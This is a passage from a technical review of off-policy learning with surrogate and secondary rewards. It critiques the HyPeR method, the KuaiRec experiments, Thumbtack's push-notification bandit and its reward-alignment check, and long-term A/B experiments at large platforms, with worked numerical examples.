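This is positive whenever the model's gradient has the same sign as the true gradient and is less than twice as large. So the theorem usually understates HyPeR's advantage over the main-text r-DR. The part it leaves out doesn't come from secondary rewards, since an analyst could get it by moving one term out of the braces.

The difference would be negligible for the two thumbnails, because the model's gradient is only 0.01. It could be large in the simulations, where the average rewards of different actions seem to differ by several times the noise. If the experiments used r-DR as the main text defines it, some of HyPeR's lead over r-DR comes from this term.

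### Giving the secondary rewards too much weight

A platform may also care about the secondary rewards for their own sake. Takehi and colleagues therefore define a combined policy value, $(1-\beta)V_r+\beta V_s$, where $V_r$ is the value in target rewards and $V_s$ the value in the sum of the secondary rewards. The full HyPeR gradient is a mixture of the same form:

$$(1-\gamma)\,\nabla\hat V_r+\gamma\,\nabla\hat V_s$$

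Here $\nabla\hat V_r$ is the three-part estimate and $\nabla\hat V_s$ is an ordinary doubly robust estimate for the secondary rewards. The natural choice is $\gamma=\beta$, which gives the right gradient on average. They propose choosing $\gamma$ separately, often higher than $\beta$, even when only the target reward matters ($\beta=0$).

An example with a one-parameter policy shows why this can work. Suppose the true target gradient is +0.010, and its estimate from the log has a standard error of 0.010. The secondary gradient is +0.020 if the rewards are aligned and −0.020 if they are not. Its estimate from the log has a standard error of 0.004, and the errors in the two estimates are independent.

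| | Target only ($\gamma=0$) | Half secondary, aligned | Half secondary, misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate | +0.010 | +0.015 | −0.005 |
| Standard error | 0.010 | 0.0054 | 0.0054 |
| Chance of a step in the wrong direction | 16% | 0.3% | 82% |
| The same with 100 times the data | about 0% | about 0% | about 100% |

When data is scarce, using the mixture leads to far fewer steps in the wrong direction if the secondary rewards are aligned with the target reward. The three-part gradient's protection against misalignment does not cover the added term, so that term brings back the bias of an ordinary surrogate. The best $\gamma$ should therefore move towards $\beta$ as the log grows.

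To choose $\gamma$, Takehi and colleagues split the log into a training part and a validation part. They train one policy for each candidate weight, estimate each policy's combined value on the validation part with the original $\beta$, and keep the weight with the highest estimate. Because the training part is smaller than the full log, the gradients are noisier than they will be in the final run, which favours too high a $\gamma$. To counter this, they bootstrap the training part, drawing rows at random with replacement until they have as many as in the full log.

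The reason they give for this remedy is doubtful, because repeated rows contain no new information. If 700 of 1,000 rows are used for training, their average has a variance proportional to $1/700$. The average of 1,000 rows resampled from those 700 has a higher variance, proportional to about $1/700+1/1000$. In their simulations, tuning with the bootstrap still led to better policies than tuning without it for a range of $\beta$ values. Something else about having more rows, such as the number of gradient steps, may explain this.

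The validation score is also noisy because it depends on the same scarce target rewards. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) warns against ranking rewards by a single off-policy score when feedback is delayed. HyPeR avoids the most basic form of this mistake by scoring every candidate on the same objective. But Takehi and colleagues acknowledge that the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high.

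### The simulations

In the simulated logs, each context has ten numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and the policy chooses among ten actions. There are five secondary rewards with averages $f(x,a)$. The average target reward mixes two components, with a dial $\lambda$ that sets their shares. One depends on context, action and $f$ in a complicated way, and the other is a plain weighted sum of $f$. By default a log has 2,000 rows, 20% of them have a target reward, $\lambda$ is 0.7 and $\beta$ is 0.3. Takehi and colleagues ran each setting 100 times and scored policies on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best possible. (The formula printed for this scale is garbled and would give the best policy a score of 0.)

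HyPeR with $\gamma=\beta$ had the highest combined value at every observation probability. This alone is weak evidence, because r-DR and s-DR don't try to maximise the combined value. The results for the target reward by itself are more informative:

- **Observation probability:** HyPeR with $\gamma=0$ always beat r-DR. When few target rewards were visible, $\gamma=0.3$ did even better than $\gamma=0$, so some deliberate bias helped the target.
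- **Sample size:** HyPeR with $\gamma=0.3$ led on small logs. As logs grew, every method that uses target rewards gained on the two that don't.
- **Correlation:** s-DR and HyPeR with $\gamma=0.3$ both did comparatively well as $\lambda$ rose, and HyPeR stayed ahead in almost all cases.

The comparison with s-DR is fair because s-DR's surrogate weights each secondary reward by the true coefficient from the second component plus some noise, which is more than an analyst would normally know. Takehi and colleagues also tried using the target where it is observed and $F(s)$ everywhere else, and this did worse than HyPeR.

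As the paper describes the simulation, the target reward depends on the average secondary rewards $f(x,a)$, not on the values $s$ recorded in the log. Given the context and action, $s$ therefore contains no further information about the target, and by Kallus and Mao's formula the gain from secondary rewards in a large log would be exactly zero. Secondary rewards can still help in a small log, because $s$ is a rough measurement of $f(x,a)$ and a model that has $s$ as an input need not learn $f$ from a few hundred target rewards. But the simulation can't show the benefit of learning that a particular viewer clicked and was probably satisfied.

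When $\beta$ was 0, so that only the target reward counted, the best weight $\gamma$ on the secondary rewards averaged 0.48 over the runs, and the tuned one averaged 0.40. These averages don't establish that the secondary rewards should get nearly half of the weight, because a weight picked at random between 0 and 1 would also average about 0.5. The same average could come from runs where the choice hardly mattered, or from some runs that favoured 0 and others that favoured 1, and the paper doesn't report the spread.

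### The KuaiRec test

Recommendation logs rarely show how a viewer would have reacted to a video that the site didn't recommend. To collect these reactions, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2022) chose 1,411 Kuaishou users and 3,327 videos (3,317 according to Takehi and colleagues), then spent 15 days inserting the videos each user had not yet watched into that user's feed. The dataset they published in *KuaiRec* covers 99.6% of the user-video pairs, and the rest are missing because some users had blocked certain video makers. Within this group of users and videos, a researcher can look up the outcome of nearly any recommendation instead of simulating it.

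Takehi and colleagues used 988 users for training and 423 for evaluation, with 100 randomly chosen videos as the actions. The target reward is the watch ratio, which is the time spent watching divided by the video's length. They generated logs of 1,000 rows and hid the target on a random 80%, leaving about 200 watch ratios, or two per video. There are four secondary rewards:

| Secondary reward | Definition | Visible to s-DR |
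|---|---|---|
| Exceptionally long viewing | 1 if the watch ratio is at least 2, otherwise 0 | yes |
| Exceptionally short viewing | −1 if the watch ratio is below 0.5, otherwise 0 | no |
| Newness | minus the time since upload | no |
| Length | length of the video | no |

HyPeR clearly beat r-DR and s-DR on the combined value. In the appendix results, it also scored highest on the target and secondary rewards separately. Tuning $\gamma$ helped most when the log was small or target rewards were especially scarce.

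The test is less realistic than it looks, because the first two secondary rewards are computed by thresholding the target, the watch ratio. On every row where the watch ratio is hidden, these two rewards still reveal to HyPeR whether it was below 0.5, between 0.5 and 2, or at least 2. A real platform that failed to record the watch ratio could not have computed these rewards either. The variance theorem implies a large gain from secondary rewards this informative, so the experiment is better evidence for the theorem than for how much clicks could help when the target is a satisfaction rating.

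A video's newness and length, by contrast, add almost no information about how long the viewer watched once the log shows which video they saw. They count towards the combined value but cannot make the three-part gradient more precise.

The surrogate in s-DR was the first threshold alone, so it could not distinguish a viewer who left at once from one who watched the whole video. This choice is defensible because Gao and colleagues, on the advice of Kuaishou's data analysts, use nearly the same threshold to mark a positive reaction. But an analyst could have built a stronger surrogate from the 200 watch ratios by regressing the target on all four secondary rewards and using the prediction, much as the *Globe* study did. HyPeR beat the crude surrogate, but the experiment did not test how far it would beat a fitted one.

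Takehi and colleagues argue that the secondary rewards are not highly correlated with the target here, because a policy trained only on the target does poorly on their sum. But newness and length make up half of that sum, and there is little reason to expect them to follow the watch ratio. The sum can therefore be poorly aligned with the target even if two other components are highly informative about it.

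The average weights in the KuaiRec runs do support the theory behind $\gamma$. With $\beta=0.3$, they were:

| Rows in the log | Best $\gamma$ | Tuned $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 2,000 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| 4,000 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| 8,000 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| 16,000 | 0.29 | 0.43 |

The best weight falls to about 0.3 as the log grows, as expected when noise stops being a problem. The tuned weight barely falls, so it is too low for the smallest log and too high for the largest, as would happen if noise in the validation scores pulled the average towards the middle. For a large log, setting $\gamma=\beta$ would probably work better than tuning.

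### When observation depends on more than context

In both experiments, the rows with a target were chosen purely at random. HyPeR's theory also covers cases where the probability of observing the target depends on the context, but not cases like the online shop from the first section, where it depends on a click.

Suppose a shop shows products A and B equally often. A gets clicks from 40% of viewers, and 5% of those buy, so it sells to 2% of viewers. B gets clicks from 10%, and 15% of those buy, so it sells to 1.5%, which makes A the better product to show. The log has a target on 25% of rows overall, and the analyst uses 25% as the observation probability for both products.

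A reward model fitted on rows with a target learns only from people who clicked, so it predicts 5% for A and 15% for B. Its predictions have no error on those rows, so the correction averages zero and HyPeR wrongly picks B. Plain importance weighting with the same observation probability gives $2\%/0.25=8\%$ for A and $1.5\%/0.25=6\%$ for B. Both figures are four times too high, but they correctly rank A above B.

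If people can't buy without clicking, the reward on a row without a click is known to be zero, and the analyst should record it as zero. If people might come back later and buy by another route that the shop can't trace, reweighting can't recover those sales because they have no chance of being recorded.

Less extreme cases are also easy to repair. Suppose half of all viewers finish a video, and 30% of those who finish like it, compared with 10% of the others, so 20% like it overall. Finishers rate it 40% of the time and the others 10%. An analyst who uses the average observation probability of 25% for everyone estimates that

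$$\frac{0.5\cdot0.4\cdot0.30+0.5\cdot0.1\cdot0.10}{0.25}=26\%$$

like the video. Dividing each group's ratings by that group's own probability gives the correct 20%. HyPeR needs only one change for this, which is to replace $p(o\mid x)$ with $p(o\mid x,a,s)$. Kallus and Mao's version already had this form in 2020, on the condition that every kind of row has some chance of a target.

No such change is enough when the chance of observing the target reward depends on its value. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data*, prove that off-policy estimates can then be biased, and point out that the observed data can't reveal whether this is happening. Suppose 1,000 people watch a video, and 60 report that they liked it, 40 report that they didn't, and 900 don't answer. The log would look the same whether 600 people liked the video and everyone answered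 10% of the time, or only 200 liked it and answered 30% of the time while the others answered 5% of the time.

A later outcome can sometimes tell the two apart, as in the method of Wei and colleagues. Such an outcome is known as a shadow variable. Suppose that 70% of those who like the video return the next week, compared with 30% of the others, and that the site sees who returns. The analyst can learn both rates from the 100 people who answered, then look for a value $b$ for each outcome that averages 1 among people who liked the video and 0 among the rest:

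$$0.7\,b_{\text{return}}+0.3\,b_{\text{leave}}=1,\qquad 0.3\,b_{\text{return}}+0.7\,b_{\text{leave}}=0$$

The solution is $b_{\text{return}}=1.75$ and $b_{\text{leave}}=-0.75$. Averaging each viewer's value over all 1,000 viewers gives the share who liked the video. If 38% return, the share is $1.75\cdot0.38-0.75\cdot0.62=20\%$. If 54% return, it is 60%.

With only 100 answers, this method's estimate would have a standard error of about 15 percentage points, because the two return rates are uncertain. The method also fails if loyal users are more likely to answer and more likely to return, whatever they thought of the video. Finally, it requires that people with every opinion sometimes answer. Wang and colleagues describe film ratings where this may not hold. If people rate only the films they enjoy, every genre appears to get five stars.

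Banks face a version of this problem in which the action determines whether the outcome is observed, because a bank sees whether a customer repays only if it approved the loan. If loan officers relied on unrecorded impressions, approved applicants are better risks than rejected ones with the same file. *Efficient Causal Decision Making with Onesided Feedback* (Chu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also uses shadow variables. In its hiring example, a candidate's age may be related to job performance but should not affect a fair employer's decision. Age works as a shadow variable only if the employers in the log were fair.

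### What a random sample of target rewards can test

The platform avoids these problems if it picks rows at random and obtains the target for every row it picks. The sampling doesn't have to be uniform, as long as each row's probability of being picked is known. Kallus and Mao give the example of a smoking study that sends more saliva tests to people who report not smoking, because their answers are more likely to be false.

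With such a sample, the analyst can also check a surrogate, even though Takehi and colleagues call the accuracy of $F(s)$ untestable. The analyst can compute $r-F(s)$ for each row in the sample and test whether it averages zero for a given action or policy.

The number of target rewards this takes depends on the size of the error that matters. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average error $\delta$ at the usual 5% level, the analyst needs about $7.85\,\sigma^2/\delta^2$ of them, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the differences. With $\sigma=0.3$, roughly what one would see if 10% of people are satisfied and the surrogate predicts little, the numbers are:

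| Average error to detect | Target rewards needed |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 71 |
| 0.04 | 442 |
| 0.02 | 1,766 |
| 0.01 | 7,065 |

These figures apply to one action or policy, evaluated on rows generated by its own choices. If the rows come from another policy's log, the analyst has to multiply the figures by the average squared importance weight. For an action that the logging policy chose 1% of the time, that factor is 100. With two hundred target rewards, as in the KuaiRec test, an analyst could detect a surrogate that was grossly wrong on average but would miss most errors of a few percentage points.

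Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, use this test to compare language models. The surrogate is a score from a cheap judge model, and the target is a label from a much more expensive one. They fit the relation between score and label on one model's answers, then use a few new labels to check whether it holds for each of the others. On 4,961 user prompts, it held for three variants of the original model. It failed for one set up to be unhelpful, whose answers were on average 0.31 worse than their scores predicted.

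With a standard deviation of 0.3, about eight labels would be enough to find an error that large. Detecting the subtler failures that Landesberg and Narayan worry about, such as a judge that slightly prefers long answers, would take far more. Their expensive labels come from GPT-5, so the study compares one model's scores with another's and not with human opinion.

Landesberg and Narayan's results show how useful a small labelled sample can be. With labels on 5% of the answers, the adjusted scores put 99% of pairs of models in the right order, at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything. The 95% confidence intervals from raw judge scores missed the true value in all 50 runs. But the method relied on generating new answers from each model. When they tried to evaluate models from another model's logged answers, importance weighting did no better than guessing, because the old model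 hardly ever produced the kind of answer the new one would give.

A surrogate that passes the test for one policy can still overrate some actions and underrate others. Policy learning tends to favor the overrated ones, so the analyst should repeat the test on the learned policy. Testing the surrogate beforehand is less necessary if the policy will be trained with HyPeR, because the third part of the gradient makes its correction using the same differences that the test averages. This correction works whether or not the differences are statistically significant. The test matters more when the platform plans to stop collecting target rewards and rely on the surrogate.

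### Choosing which rewards to observe

Takehi and colleagues leave a trial on a live platform and an extension to reinforcement learning to future work. Others have since studied reinforcement learning from logs with few recorded rewards, although without secondary rewards. *Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a limit on how much value the learned policy can lose. This limit requires the rows with rewards to cover only the situations and actions that the best policy would produce, not everything in the log.

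That result suggests using a labelling budget on the kinds of rows that good policies are likely to produce. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) compares rules for choosing which rewards to obtain, then fills in the missing ones with deliberately cautious estimates and trains a policy on the completed log. Choosing rows this way may use a small budget better than random sampling. But if the rule gives some rows no chance of being labelled, a correction like HyPeR's is impossible for those rows, and the policy depends on the estimates being cautious enough.

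## Push notifications at Thumbtack

HyPeR corrects a surrogate with a few observed target rewards, but a system that learns from each day's results may have none yet for its recent choices. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, by Lee, Dash and colleagues at the online marketplace Thumbtack, describes such a system. A bandit chose which of about five push notifications to send to each user of "a large consumer marketplace", presumably Thumbtack. The target reward was a conversion, such as a purchase or booking, within 30 days.

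A month was too long to wait, so the team trained the bandit on a signal that arrived the same day. Users who gave the signal were more likely to convert, but the messages that drew the most signals tended to lead to the fewest conversions. The correlation between the two rankings was about −0.8, where −1 would be an exact reversal. Lee and colleagues don't reveal what the signal was or how many users there were, for confidentiality reasons.

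### Correlation across users and across messages

A hypothetical example shows how both facts can be true. A marketplace sends each of five messages to a random fifth of its users, and the signal is whether a user opens the app that day.

| Message | Open the app the same day | Convert within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| A | 22% | 3.2% |
| B | 21% | 3.0% |
| C | 20% | 3.4% |
| D | 19% | 3.8% |
| E | 18% | 3.6% |

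Suppose that 10% of the people who open the app convert, compared with 1.75% of the others. Someone with a leaking pipe opens the app whatever the message says, and then hires a plumber. The need for a plumber causes both events, much as scarring affected both heartbeat and survival in the heart-drug example. The bandit can choose the message but can't affect who needs a plumber. If it chooses the message that gets the most people to open the app, it sends A, which leads to fewer conversions than picking messages at random (3.4%) or always sending D.

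The covariance between signal $s$ and conversion $r$ splits into two parts, where $\bar s_a$ and $\bar r_a$ are the averages for message $a$:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(s,r)=\mathbb{E}_a\big[\operatorname{Cov}(s,r\mid a)\big]+\operatorname{Cov}_a(\bar s_a,\bar r_a)$$

The first part, from differences between users who received the same message, is 0.013232. The second, from differences between messages, is only −0.000032. If the second part were +0.000032 instead, the user-level correlation would rise from 0.182 to 0.183. An analyst who looks only at users therefore has almost no chance of noticing that the signal ranks the messages backwards.

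Cancer researchers make the same distinction. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) discusses an analysis of 12 breast cancer trials with 11,955 patients. Patients with no detectable tumour after pre-surgery treatment had a much lower risk of relapse or death (a hazard ratio of 0.44). But a treatment's effect on the proportion of such patients explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on relapse or death. This may be because doctors treat patients more aggressively after surgery if some of the tumour remains, which can cancel out the difference between the initial treatments. A marketplace would have a similar problem if it sent extra offers to people who ignored the first message.

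Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *DCEO*, use this distinction to build a surrogate for Alibaba's shopping search. They look for the score that they predict would raise a user's long-term purchases most if it increased, rather than the score that best predicts those purchases. They estimate this effect by comparing users, adjusting for profile and purchase history, so an unrecorded need could bias the estimate. A 41-day randomised test provides better evidence, with sales 0.36% higher than under the conventional surrogate.

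### The alignment check

Lee and colleagues propose checking alignment before training a bandit. The check requires a log in which chance decided who got which message, and in which the conversions have had time to arrive. It goes as follows:

1. Check that the signal and conversions go together across users.
2. For each message, compute the average signal and the conversion rate among everyone who received it.
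3. Rank the messages by each of these averages.
4. Compute the correlation between the two rankings. With $K$ messages and a difference of $d_a$ between the two ranks of message $a$, it is $\rho=1-6\sum_a d_a^2/(K(K^2-1))$.
5. Resample the log many times and repeat the calculation, to see how much $\rho$ varies.
6. Reject the surrogate if $\rho$ is clearly negative. Otherwise, treat it as a candidate for a live test, and repeat the check from time to time.

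In the made-up marketplace, the ranks differ by 3, 3, 0, 3 and 3, so $\rho=1-6\cdot36/120=-0.8$. In the real case, the correlation became positive when the signal was measured over a longer window.

A positive correlation isn't enough to approve a surrogate. With five messages, $\rho$ can be +0.4 even when the message with the best signal has the second-worst conversion rate. Alignment can also change. Buyse and colleagues reported that in advanced colorectal cancer, effects on tumour progression explained 98% of the variation in survival effects in an early set of trials but only 46% in a later one, after more follow-up treatments became available.

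With only five messages, the check also has very little statistical power. As Lane shows in *Rank Randomization for Association (Spearman's ρ)*, five items have 120 possible orders, and only a perfect correlation passes a two-sided test at the 5% level. Eight of the 120 orders give −0.8 or lower, so a signal unrelated to conversions would have a correlation this low about 7% of the time. The real uncertainty is greater because the averages behind the ranks are noisy. Lee and colleagues therefore call their result a directional flag. It is still a good reason to drop the same-day signal, since they had an alternative whose correlation had the right sign.

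Noise can also make a misaligned surrogate pass. If message A happens to reach more people with leaking pipes, both of its averages will be too high. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024) shows for experiments at Netflix that the user-level covariance affects comparisons between treatments in this way, by an amount inversely proportional to the number of users. In the made-up marketplace, this effect outweighs the true reversal if fewer than about 330 people receive each message. It can't explain the −0.8, because it pushes the correlation upwards.

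A simple remedy is to compute the average signals from one half of the users and the conversion rates from the other. Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, did this for 262 experiments at the fashion retailer Zalando, with 69 candidate surrogates. Surrogates with a stronger user-level correlation with the target also tended to agree with it better across treatments (a rank correlation of 0.65). So user-level correlation may help an analyst shortlist surrogates, but it can't show that a particular one ranks the messages correctly.

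### Two tests with a known answer

Lee and colleagues first tried the check on simulated users. The five messages had conversion rates evenly spaced from 10% to 30%. The surrogate was the conversion plus noise and a bonus that depended on the message. The largest bonus went to the worst message in one version and to the best message in the other.

| | Bonus favours the worst message | Bonus favours the best message |
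|---|---|---|
| Correlation across users | +0.77 | +0.80 |
| Correlation across messages | −1.0 | +1.0 |
| Message the policy sends | the worst | the best |
| Conversion rate | 10% | 30% |

Random messages would convert 20% of users, so the misaligned surrogate does 50% worse than chance and 67% worse than the best message. The correlation across users is nearly the same in both versions. The result also held with 3 to 20 messages, but this is an easy test because the simulation contained a complete reversal for the check to detect.

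The other test used a public dataset that describes forest patches by 54 map measurements. Each patch has one of seven types of tree cover. The action is to name a type, and the target reward is 1 if the name is right. The surrogate is a classifier's confidence in each type.

Analysts often give rare classes extra weight when they train a classifier, so that it learns to predict them. Lee and colleagues weighted each example by $(1/p)^\gamma$, where $p$ is its type's share of the data. With $\gamma=2$, an example of a type that makes up 1% of the data counts 2,500 times as much as one of a type that makes up 50%. The classifier then tends to predict the rare type even where the common one is a thousand times more likely.

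| $\gamma$ | Policy's accuracy compared with the best fixed action | Correlation across actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% higher | +1.0 |
| 2 | 27% lower | +0.21 |
| 4 | 83% lower | −0.82 |

The best fixed action is to always name the most common type, which is right for about 49% of patches. The policy's accuracy therefore falls from roughly 73% to 8%.

The action-level check worked less well here than Lee and colleagues suggest. At $\gamma=2$, the policy was already worse than always naming the same type, but the correlation across actions was still positive. That correlation turned clearly negative at $\gamma=3$, while the correlation across patches was still slightly positive (+0.05), so the action-level check did give the earlier warning. Lee and colleagues also describe the reweighting as routine, but the usual choice is $\gamma=1$ or less, and the damage they report comes from much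 heavier weights.

### Reversals within groups of users

The check averages over all users, whereas a contextual bandit chooses separately for each kind of user. Suppose there are two messages and two equally large groups:

| | Signal, A | Signal, B | Conversion, A | Conversion, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeowners | 40% | 42% | 10% | 4% |
| Renters | 30% | 10% | 2% | 3% |
| Everyone | 35% | 26% | 6% | 3.5% |

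Averaged over all users, message A does better on both measures, so the surrogate passes. But within each group, the signal is higher for the message that converts fewer users. A bandit trained on the signal therefore sends B to homeowners and A to renters, and 3% of users convert, fewer than if everyone got A or everyone got B.

This check can also reject a useful surrogate. It would have rejected suppression for the robust and fragile patients, even though suppression indicated the right treatment for each group. An analyst can test for sign preservation by running the check separately for each group, but the samples are then smaller.

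In another of Lee and colleagues' simulations, there are five kinds of user, and each kind converts at 40% with its own best message and 15% with the others. Every message has the same average conversion rate, 20%, so any differences in the observed averages are noise. But a policy that matches messages to users doubles the conversion rate to 40%.

### Rewards that arrive often enough to learn from

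A well-aligned surrogate is of little use if it is available too rarely for the bandit to learn from. Lee and colleagues call the share of rows with a usable signal the reward density. To isolate its effect, they simulated two surrogates that favoured the same message for every user, one available on every row and the other on 10% of rows.

When they trained a policy on the whole log at once, both surrogates led to the best policy, so an ordinary offline estimate rated them as equal. They then replayed the log in order, as if the bandit were learning live. At each row the bandit picks a message. If its choice matches the one in the log, it sees the reward and updates its model; otherwise it skips the row. With five equally common messages, it can use only about a fifth of the log, and with the sparse surrogate only about a fiftieth. The bandit with the dense surrogate pulled ahead by as much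 as 50 points before the other caught up. (These must be percentage points of improvement over random messages, because the conversion rates only range from 15% to 40%.)

The full log produced a tie because it was large. Its training part had 84,000 rows and 25 combinations of user type and message. That leaves about 340 sparse rewards for each combination, which is plenty to distinguish 40% from 15%. On a much smaller log, training all at once would have shown a difference too. A live bandit always starts with little data, so reward density affects how many users get poor messages while it learns.

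The same thing happened on simulated logs from the Open Bandit Pipeline, a public toolkit. After 18,000 rows, the bandit had closed about three quarters of the gap between random choice and the best policy with the dense surrogate, and about two fifths with the sparse one. Delayed rewards also slow learning. In a simulation where rewards arrived 14 days late, the bandit still hadn't settled on a good policy after 60 days.

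In the real system, density meant the share of users with a nonzero signal. A zero is still information, but when events are rare, the number of users needed to detect a given relative difference is roughly inversely proportional to the event rate, so tripling the rate cuts that number to about a third. This holds only if the extra events respond to the message as strongly as the original ones did. Counting app visits that would have happened anyway adds noise.

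### Narrow intervals around the wrong value

An analyst who has found an aligned and dense surrogate will usually estimate the policy's value from the log, with a confidence interval. As in Riverside, the interval reflects only noise, so an error that is the same in every sample doesn't widen it. The direct method, which averages a reward model's predictions, is especially prone to this:

| Data | True value of the policy | Direct method's interval |
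|---|---|---|
| Clicks at ZOZOTOWN, a fashion shop | 0.00420 | 0.00438 to 0.00474 |
| Forest cover | 0.729 | 0.679 to 0.688 |

Both intervals are narrow and miss the true values. In simulations, the direct method's error did not shrink as the log grew from 500 to 50,000 rows. Importance weighting gave intervals that contained the true values, but at ZOZOTOWN they were about 0.008 wide, nearly twice the click rate, which is too wide to help much in choosing a policy.

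There are other causes besides a wrong model. *JUBILEE* (Prado, de Jesus and colleagues, 2026) simulated debt collection and estimated how much a policy of visiting debtors would recover per loan. It computed 90% intervals in two ways, by resampling the loans with the fitted model held fixed and by refitting the model on every resample.

| | Average width | Runs in which the interval contained the truth |
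|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | \$1 | 0 of 20 |
| Refitted model | \$71 | 19 of 20 |
| Refitted model, with hidden causes of visits | \$59 | 2 of 20 |

The interval in the first row leaves out the uncertainty in the model itself, and refitting corrects this. In the last row, collectors visited difficult debtors more often for reasons missing from the log, so visits looked less effective than they were, and refitting repeated the same error each time. Intervals based only on randomised decisions contained the true value in 17 of 20 such runs, but they were \$186 wide.

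Thumbtack's log was randomised, so hidden causes were not a concern. Lee and colleagues warn about simple resampling mistakes, such as computing an interval for the mean of the resampled estimates. With 1,000 resamples, that interval is about 32 times too narrow for the policy's value, and can make every candidate look like a significant improvement. With correct intervals, none of their candidate rewards clearly beat the policy already in use.

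This is common when a policy always sends each user one particular message, because its choices match only a fifth of the log. If the log covers 100,000 people and 3.4% convert, the estimate uses data from about 20,000 people and has a margin of error of 0.25 percentage points. That is 7% of the conversion rate, which may well be more than better targeting can add.

### The later deployment

Lee and colleagues then used their checks to choose a reward for a new live test, again with five messages. The bandit kept 10% of its traffic random for evaluation. Adding a measure of user sessions to the reward roughly tripled the share of users with a non-zero signal without changing the learned policy. On the random traffic, a one-day reward would have favoured messages that ranked from the middle to the bottom on conversions after 25 days. This agrees with the earlier finding but adds little support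 for it, because the messages' conversion rates were so close that their order could easily be due to chance.

The new system had no detectable effect on the company's overall results. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the messages performing about equally well in the group of users responsible for most conversions. If so, the choice of reward could have made little difference in that group, even if the reward was misaligned. In one group where the messages did differ, the bandit's choices did 43% better than random ones ($z=3.11$). That result would remain significant at the 5% level after a correction for 25 groups, but Lee and colleagues rightly call it exploratory.

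A bandit can also beat random messages without having learned to personalise. In a simulation where user characteristics made no difference, a contextual policy beat random choice by 11.6% because it avoided the worse messages. In the original marketplace data, only the contextual policy beat random choice, but the estimated gain from personalising rather than sending everyone the best single message was about zero.

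To test whether their choice of reward was better, Lee and colleagues would have had to randomly assign users to a bandit trained on the same-day signal or to one trained on the chosen reward, then compare conversions after 30 days. They did not run this experiment. If the two bandits settled on messages A and D of the made-up marketplace, with conversion rates of 3.2% and 3.8%, about 15,000 users in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With messages as similar as those in the later deployment, even a far larger test might find no difference, so the company would need more varied messages first.

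## Long-run experiments at large online platforms

Thumbtack never ran the month-long comparison that would have tested its choice of surrogate, but larger platforms have years of experience with such tests. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a day-long workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities. Platforms with over 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and most experiments in the industry last two weeks or less. Each experiment gives a changed version of the product to some users, chosen at random, and the company then decides whether to launch the change for everyone. A typical problem is to use a week of clicks, likes and return visits to predict how a new ranking algorithm will affect the number of daily users in six months.

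### How often early and late results agree

Most of the experts thought that early and later effects rarely have opposite signs. They suspected that reversals seem more common than they are because interesting results are more likely to be published.

The largest public check of surrogates comes from Netflix. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared 1,098 changed versions of Netflix's personalisation algorithms with the existing ones. The target was a user's average daily outcome over 63 days. The surrogate was a prediction of that average from the same outcome on each of the first 14 days. Researchers call such early measurements of the target autosurrogates. A version counted as a launch if its estimated effect was positive and statistically significant.

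The two-week and two-month launch decisions matched in about 95% of cases. The surrogate recommended 65% of all two-month launches, and 79% of the launches it recommended were also launches at two months. None of the versions it recommended turned out to be significantly harmful.

The 95% agreement is less impressive than it sounds. These figures imply that the two-month decision was to launch about 10% of versions, so a company that never launched anything would have matched it about 90% of the time. The 63-day average also includes the 14 days used for the prediction, and both estimates come from the same users, so a lucky sample of users raises both. The average can also hide a reversal, since a change that raised the outcome by 1% for the first 14 days and lowered it by 0.2% for the other 49 would still have a positive 63-day average.

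Two-week tests may be worth using for their speed, even though they miss a third of the good changes. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix would need about 53% more of these tests to find as many winners, while the shorter cycle would allow up to four times as many tests. This assumes that the extra ideas are as good as the current ones.

Effects change in size much more often than in sign. Sigerson and colleagues cite a badge feature at Pinterest that raised daily users by 7% at first and by 2.5% later. At the music service Pandora, the effects of showing more or fewer adverts could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months. These differences matter when a change costs money. If the Pinterest feature had needed to raise daily users by 3% to pay for itself, it would have passed an early test and then lost money.

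### Clickbait, tabloid videos and slow losses

The best-known reversals involve the quality of what a platform shows. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) describe two in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*. Facebook removed some of the quality terms from its ranking formula for a random group of users, the most important being those against clickbait and "adsfarm" content. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. YouTube demoted videos that it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. Both accounts are brief and give no margins of error.

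In both cases, low-quality items got a quick response from users but seem to have given them less reason to come back. A made-up platform shows how this produces a reversal. It lets more clickbait into its feed, and users immediately do 1% more on each visit. They also start to visit less often, by 2% in the end, with half of that decline in the first 30 days. (The experts gave about a month as the time that ranking changes on social media take to show half of their effect on daily users.)

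| | Activity per visit | Number of visits | Total activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 7 | +1% | −0.3% | +0.7% |
| Day 14 | +1% | −0.6% | +0.4% |
| Day 30 | +1% | −1.0% | 0.0% |
| Day 90 | +1% | −1.8% | −0.8% |
| Eventually | +1% | −2.0% | −1.0% |

A two-week test of total activity would favour the clickbait, even though the surrogate is the target measured early. The effect on the number of visits has the right sign from the start, and visits would be a better surrogate here, but the early effect is small and hard to detect.

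Sigerson and colleagues cite a similar case at the search engine Bing, which deliberately made its results worse. Users put more effort into refining their searches, then gradually came back less often. The experts also named some pricing experiments and games that charge players so aggressively that they leave.

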